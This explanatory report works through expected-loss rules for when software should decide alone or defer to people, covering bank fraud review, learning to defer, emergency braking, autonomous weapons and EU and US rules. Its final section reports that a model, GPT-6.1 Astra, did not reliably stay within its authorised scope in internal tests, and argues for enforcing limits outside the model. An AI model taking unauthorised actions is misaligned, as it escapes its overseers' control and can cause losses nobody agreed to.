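Chow assumed that every rejection costs the same. If c is that cost as a share of the cost of an error, the machine should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident, as Mozannar and Sontag (2020) explain in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. For the bank's ordinary payments, c is 8/200, so the software has to be at least 96 percent confident. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a more general rule, in which the cost of rejection varies from case to case, as the cost of delay does here. The machine doesn't need an exact estimate of its chance of being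 right. If the limit is 80 percent, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88 or 96, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out.

Chow also showed that passing on more cases brings diminishing returns. According to *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), the rate at which passing on cases at the limit removes the software's errors equals the limit itself. With a limit of 4 percent, the analyst reviews 25 borderline cases for every error the software would have made, and makes half an error on average while reviewing them. Preventing one error overall therefore takes 50 reviews, which at $4 each cost $200, the same as the error. Reviewing safer cases would cost more than it saved.

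### Adding a safe default

Many systems have a third option, a default action that limits the harm until someone can decide. A car can stop, and a bank can freeze an account. Suppose a freeze costs $10 in annoyance and missed payments, and stops any theft at once. The delay no longer costs $60, so a freeze followed by a review costs 10 + 3 + 4, or $17. If customers can lift the freeze themselves by confirming the payments on their phones, the total falls to $10.

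| Situation | Cheapest alternative to the software's decision | Cost | Software decides alone below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary payments | Review | $8 | 4% |
| Possible theft in progress, no freeze | Review | $67 | 33.5% |
| The same, with a freeze | Freeze, then review | $17 | 8.5% |
| The same, and customers can lift the freeze | Freeze | $10 | 5% |

A low-cost default removes most of the reason to let an inaccurate machine decide quickly. But the cost of the default has to include the harm it can do, such as the rear-end crashes that emergency stops sometimes cause. If one freeze in 20 left a customer stranded abroad at a cost of $200, the average freeze would cost $20 and the limit in the last row would be 10 percent. Some systems have no such default; an aircraft, for example, can't stop in the air.

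### Learning to defer

People are better at some cases than at others, so a single error rate for the reviewer can mislead. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes software that looks for skin cancer but is poor at recognising tumours without pigment. Chow's rule would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the software should decide despite its uncertainty. The paper's alternative, *learning to defer*, trains the software to predict when the person it works with will do better.

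The researchers tested the idea on records of criminal defendants, with software that predicted who would reoffend. Because real judges' decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate, a second program with extra information stood in for the judge. In one test, the researchers randomly reversed 30 percent of this judge's answers about younger defendants, which made it less accurate overall than the software. The best combinations of the two still did better than either alone, because the software mostly referred older defendants to the judge, whose answers about them had not been reversed.

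Mozannar and Sontag proved that, if all errors are equally bad and reviews carry no penalty, the software should defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the software's best answer. They add "defer" to the list of possible answers. Training then rewards the right label and, if the person also got that case right, "defer" too. Suppose that for one kind of image the best label is right 70 percent of the time and the person 80 percent. Ideal training would give the label a weight of 0.7/1.8, or 39 percent, and "defer" a weight of 0.8/1.8, or 44 percent, so the software would defer.

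In one test, the software sorted photographs into ten classes, with a simulated reviewer based on the answers of real online workers. The reviewer alone was right 95.2 percent of the time, and the two together were right 96.3 percent of the time. The software decided about half the images itself and got 99.2 percent of those right, so the main benefit was halving the reviewer's work. An older method, which estimates the software's and the reviewer's confidence separately and picks the higher, scored 95.1 percent, no better than the reviewer alone.

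A combination of software and a reviewer can also be less fair than either alone. In a test on tweets, the software flagged harmless tweets in African-American English 23 percentage points more often than other harmless tweets. The simulated reviewer's gap was 3 points. When the older method combined the two, the gap was 45 points, and Mozannar and Sontag's method was not much better.

Reviewers also get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7 percent in the early morning to 71.7 percent in the late morning. If tiredness likewise raised the bank analyst's error rate from 2 to 5 percent, the software's limit for ordinary payments would rise from 4 to 7 percent.

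Mou and colleagues trained software to follow such changes from the time of day and from whether the reviewer's recent answers had proved right. On chest X-rays, the software raised the average chance that an image with a given finding would be ranked above one without it from 79 to 84 percent. But the radiologist was simulated, and the researchers exaggerated the fatigue to make differences between the methods easier to see. When they replayed the real answers of three people who had labelled photographs, accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, and the smallest gain could be due to chance. The method in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead tracks how much work the reviewer has already done, and keeps the share of cases sent to people between a minimum and a maximum.

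Every case sent to a reviewer also makes later ones wait. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes this delay in the cost of deferring. Suppose each waiting case costs the bank $1 a minute, and the analyst has a 50 percent chance of finishing a case in any given minute. If no more cases arrive, the paper's formula implies that adding a case to an empty queue costs $2 in waiting, while adding a tenth costs $20. With the analyst's $3 wage and 2 percent error rate, the software's limit rises from 4.5 percent when the queue is empty to 13.5 percent when nine cases are waiting.

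The bank also learns whether the software was right only when the analyst reviews the case. If the bank overestimates the software's accuracy on some kind of payment, it stops sending those payments for review and never discovers the mistake. Saketos and colleagues' method therefore starts with a pessimistic estimate of accuracy and raises it only as reviews come in. By the 3/n rule, the bank would need about 75 reviewed cases in a row without an error to show that the software's error rate is below 4 percent.

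### What breaks the rule

Chow's rule needs exact probabilities, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes these as impossible to know in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites research in which the rule performed badly when the estimates were far from the true values. Overconfidence is the most dangerous kind of error. The language model Gemma, for example, was probably wrong on about 15 percent of the answers it gave with near certainty. If the bank's software were equally overconfident, it would decide those cases alone at an average cost of $30, when a review would cost $8. The bank can correct for this by checking how often answers at each level of confidence are wrong and using those figures in the rule.

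These figures cover only the kinds of cases that someone has checked. For unfamiliar situations, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a design, based on a theory of human perception, in which the system checks its predictions against its sensor readings. If the error is small, the system just adjusts its model of the road, but a large error triggers a slower process that reasons about the scene or tries a different model. This won't help when a dangerous scene looks normal, such as a row of parked cars with a child hidden behind it.

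The rule also treats each decision separately, but cars that run the same software can get stuck at the same time, as Waymo's did in the San Francisco power cut. Suppose each of 1,000 driverless cars has a one in 1,000 chance of getting stuck on a given day. If they fail independently, one car gets stuck on an average day, and the chance of ten or more is less than one in a million. If they share a fault, all 1,000 get stuck on the same day about once every three years. If one stuck car costs $10 and 1,000 stuck at once cost $1 million, the average daily loss is $10 with independent faults and $1,000 with a shared one.

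Someone has to estimate what an error costs, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* notes that such costs are usually unknown. It can be enough to find the cost at which the decision would change. If the software is wrong 3 percent of the time and the analyst 2 percent, a $4 review by the analyst is worthwhile when an error costs more than 4/(0.03 − 0.02), or $400. Someone who puts that cost at $1,000 and someone who puts it at $1 million can then agree on a review. But this works only if they agree that losses to different people can be added together. A system that saved ten car passengers a year and killed two more cyclists would reduce total deaths, but cyclists could still reasonably object.

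### Sorting messages and emergency braking

A company that sorts customers' messages can usually wait an hour, and most of the context it needs is in the text or the customer's records. Suppose a misdirected message costs $5, a review costs 50 cents, the delay costs 10 cents, and staff misdirect 4 percent of messages. The software should decide alone when its chance of error is below 16 percent. The best decision models that Chen and colleagues tested got about 27 percent of text questions wrong, but they return a separate probability for each question, so the company can let the model handle messages whose chance of error is below the limit and send the rest to staff. For a message that might report a dangerous product, where a mistake could cost $5,000, the limit falls to just over 4 percent. The company should also have staff check a random sample of the messages the model handled alone,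 because otherwise it won't notice if the model gets worse.

Emergency braking leaves no time for a driver to review the decision. Even in urgent situations, drivers need more than 2 seconds on average to take back control, and in the example of the ball on the residential street, only 0.93 seconds are available. The car must therefore either brake or not brake. With the values used earlier, where a needless stop loses 1 unit and braking for a real child gains 99, it should brake when the chance of a child is above 1 percent.

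Needless stops can also lead drivers to switch the system off. Suppose one needless stop in 50 has this effect, and the system would otherwise have prevented one such collision later. A needless stop then counts as about 3 units instead of 1, and the car should brake only if the chance of a child is above roughly 3 percent. This calculation supports the decision by Auto GCAS's designers to rank avoiding needless interventions above saving the aircraft. Emergency braking has roughly halved the number of cars that run into the vehicle ahead, so the case for delegating that decision is strong. For a child hidden behind a parked car, the more useful decision is how fast to drive, which the software or the driver can make seconds earlier.

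### Passing a stopped school bus

A car that has stopped for a school bus has a safe default, which is to keep waiting. Suppose waiting another minute or two costs $2, and passing the bus while its signals are on costs $10,000 on average, because it carries a small chance of killing a child. The car should then drive on only if the chance that the signals are on is below 0.02 percent.

A remote assistant can't provide that much certainty. Suppose the car's cameras put the chance that the signals are on at 99 percent, and the assistant answers such questions wrongly 2 percent of the time. If the two make mistakes independently, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the signals are on after the assistant says "No":

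(0.99 × 0.02) / (0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98) = 67%

If another assistant, who had not seen this answer, also said "No", the chance would fall to about 4 percent, still 200 times the limit. Even if the bus had broken down with its lights flashing, and waiting for it cost $100, the limit would be only 1 percent. A third "No" would bring the chance below 1 percent if the assistants' mistakes were independent, but three people watching the same blurred video may well make the same mistake.

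Waymo can therefore let its software decide to stop, but it shouldn't let either the software or a single assistant decide to pass while the cameras show flashing lights. The law also requires drivers to wait, so the company isn't free to weigh a child's safety against a passenger's time.

### Using force

The time available to decide whether to use force varies widely. A crew defending a base against an incoming missile may have seconds, while the planners of an attack on a building may have days. In both cases the context is hard to read because it includes who is there and what they intend, which an opponent will try to hide. An opponent can also look for situations in which the machine fails, so its error rate may be higher in battle than in tests.

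Counting lives is not enough to decide when to fire. Suppose a Patriot crew knows that a real missile would kill 20 soldiers and that a mistaken launch would kill two allied airmen. To minimize expected deaths, the crew should fire whenever the chance of a missile is above 2/22, or about 9 percent. But launches near that limit would hit allied aircraft about ten times out of 11, and few air forces would fly under such a rule. The law of war doesn't rely only on counting lives either, since the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt.

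The case for delegation is therefore strongest for shooting down incoming missiles and shells in an area free of friendly aircraft, where the target is an object and people would be too slow. It is weakest for choosing people as targets, which can depend on whether someone is surrendering or wounded, or is a farmer carrying a spade. Attackers often have time for a person to check the target, although military planners expect to have less time in future. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes US targeting doctrine from April 2026, which states that the speed of war and opponents' own AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". If both sides reason like this, each side's faster weapons shorten the other's time to decide, and the pressure to delegate grows even if neither side's machines get better at identifying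 people.

### Decisions that some would never delegate

Some people think certain decisions should stay with humans however rarely a machine would get them wrong. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly answer for a wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon, because the programmer could not foresee it, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Others object that the people put at risk, like the cyclists above, never agreed to it. Christof Heyns, then a UN human-rights expert, raised an objection based on dignity in a 2013 report. He asked whether letting machines decide whom to kill might be inherently wrong, even if they could follow the law of war, because no human would deliberate over the death.

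The usual reply is that people can die because a human decides too slowly. The student pilot who passed out over Arizona would probably have died if Auto GCAS had needed someone's approval. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has also argued that machines could one day behave better in battle than soldiers, because they don't act out of fear or anger.

This reply works well when the human role is a formality. The operator in the Afghan strike had the power to refuse but no time to use it, so his approval made him answerable without giving the family real protection. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. A law that makes the manufacturer or the army liable in advance would assign responsibility more honestly. Consent is harder to get on a public street, but voters can give a form of it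 through their city or national government, as they do for human drivers.

The reply is weaker against the objection from dignity, which doesn't depend on results. But that objection concerns judgements about people, such as whether to kill a man or keep him in prison. A car that brakes for a child isn't judging the child, so the objection doesn't apply to it. When people are being judged, an hour's delay often does little harm, so the argument from speed has less force. The two sides conflict when a machine would judge people both faster and more accurately. Someone who would insist on a human decision if it caused one extra death, but not if it caused 1,000, is in effect giving dignity a very large weight in the formula. Someone who would insist on it however many extra deaths it caused rejects the formula for that kind of decision.

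### The rules in late 2026

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions where a contract requires such a decision, a specific law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human review and contest the outcome. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so a formal human signature at the end isn't enough to avoid the rule. The article suits decisions such as refused loans, which a person can reconsider, but does little for decisions that nobody can reverse.

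Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. When a system identifies people from a distance by their faces or other features, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into certain regulated products. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 delayed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

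The article doesn't apply directly to most of the decisions discussed here. The act excludes military systems and leaves road vehicles largely to separate legislation, and sorting customers' messages isn't normally a high-risk use. Sorting emergency calls is high-risk, and having a person approve each call's ranking may delay an ambulance. But the law requires effective oversight, not approval of every decision, so a dispatcher who watches the ranking and can change it could be enough.

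The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts from this review some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as they don't select people as targets. This division is close to the one the expected-loss rule supports.

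These terms may change, because a presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report. The April targeting doctrine already describes future systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them. Yet a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls for updating the definitions and describes a lack of agreement on what an autonomous weapon is.

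No international treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. On 21 November 2026, the parties agreed only to work on an instrument for two years and left open whether it will be binding, as Anews reports in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross, which regretted the outcome, wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to limit the rest.

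### Competence and authority

A machine can be good at a decision and still not be allowed to make it. Similarly, a new bank employee may judge refunds well but have no authority to pay out more than $100. Judging well and respecting the limit are different qualities, and the bank needs to know that the employee has both.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra shows the difference. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the model's public release, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Greater accuracy wouldn't necessarily correct this. A more capable model may even find more unauthorised ways to finish a task.

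The expected-loss rule doesn't cover a model that goes beyond its authority, because e is the chance of choosing wrongly among the actions on offer. Such a model takes an action nobody offered it, and the loss may be far greater than L. Companies therefore have to enforce the limits outside the model, as in TypeSafe's refund example, where ordinary code applies the spending limit whatever probability Jev returns. This is fairly easy with a decision model, which can only return probabilities for the options it receives. It is much harder with an agent that writes and runs its own programs, because each program can do things the company did not list. Accuracy tests are a poor measure of this risk if they let the model choose only among permitted actions.
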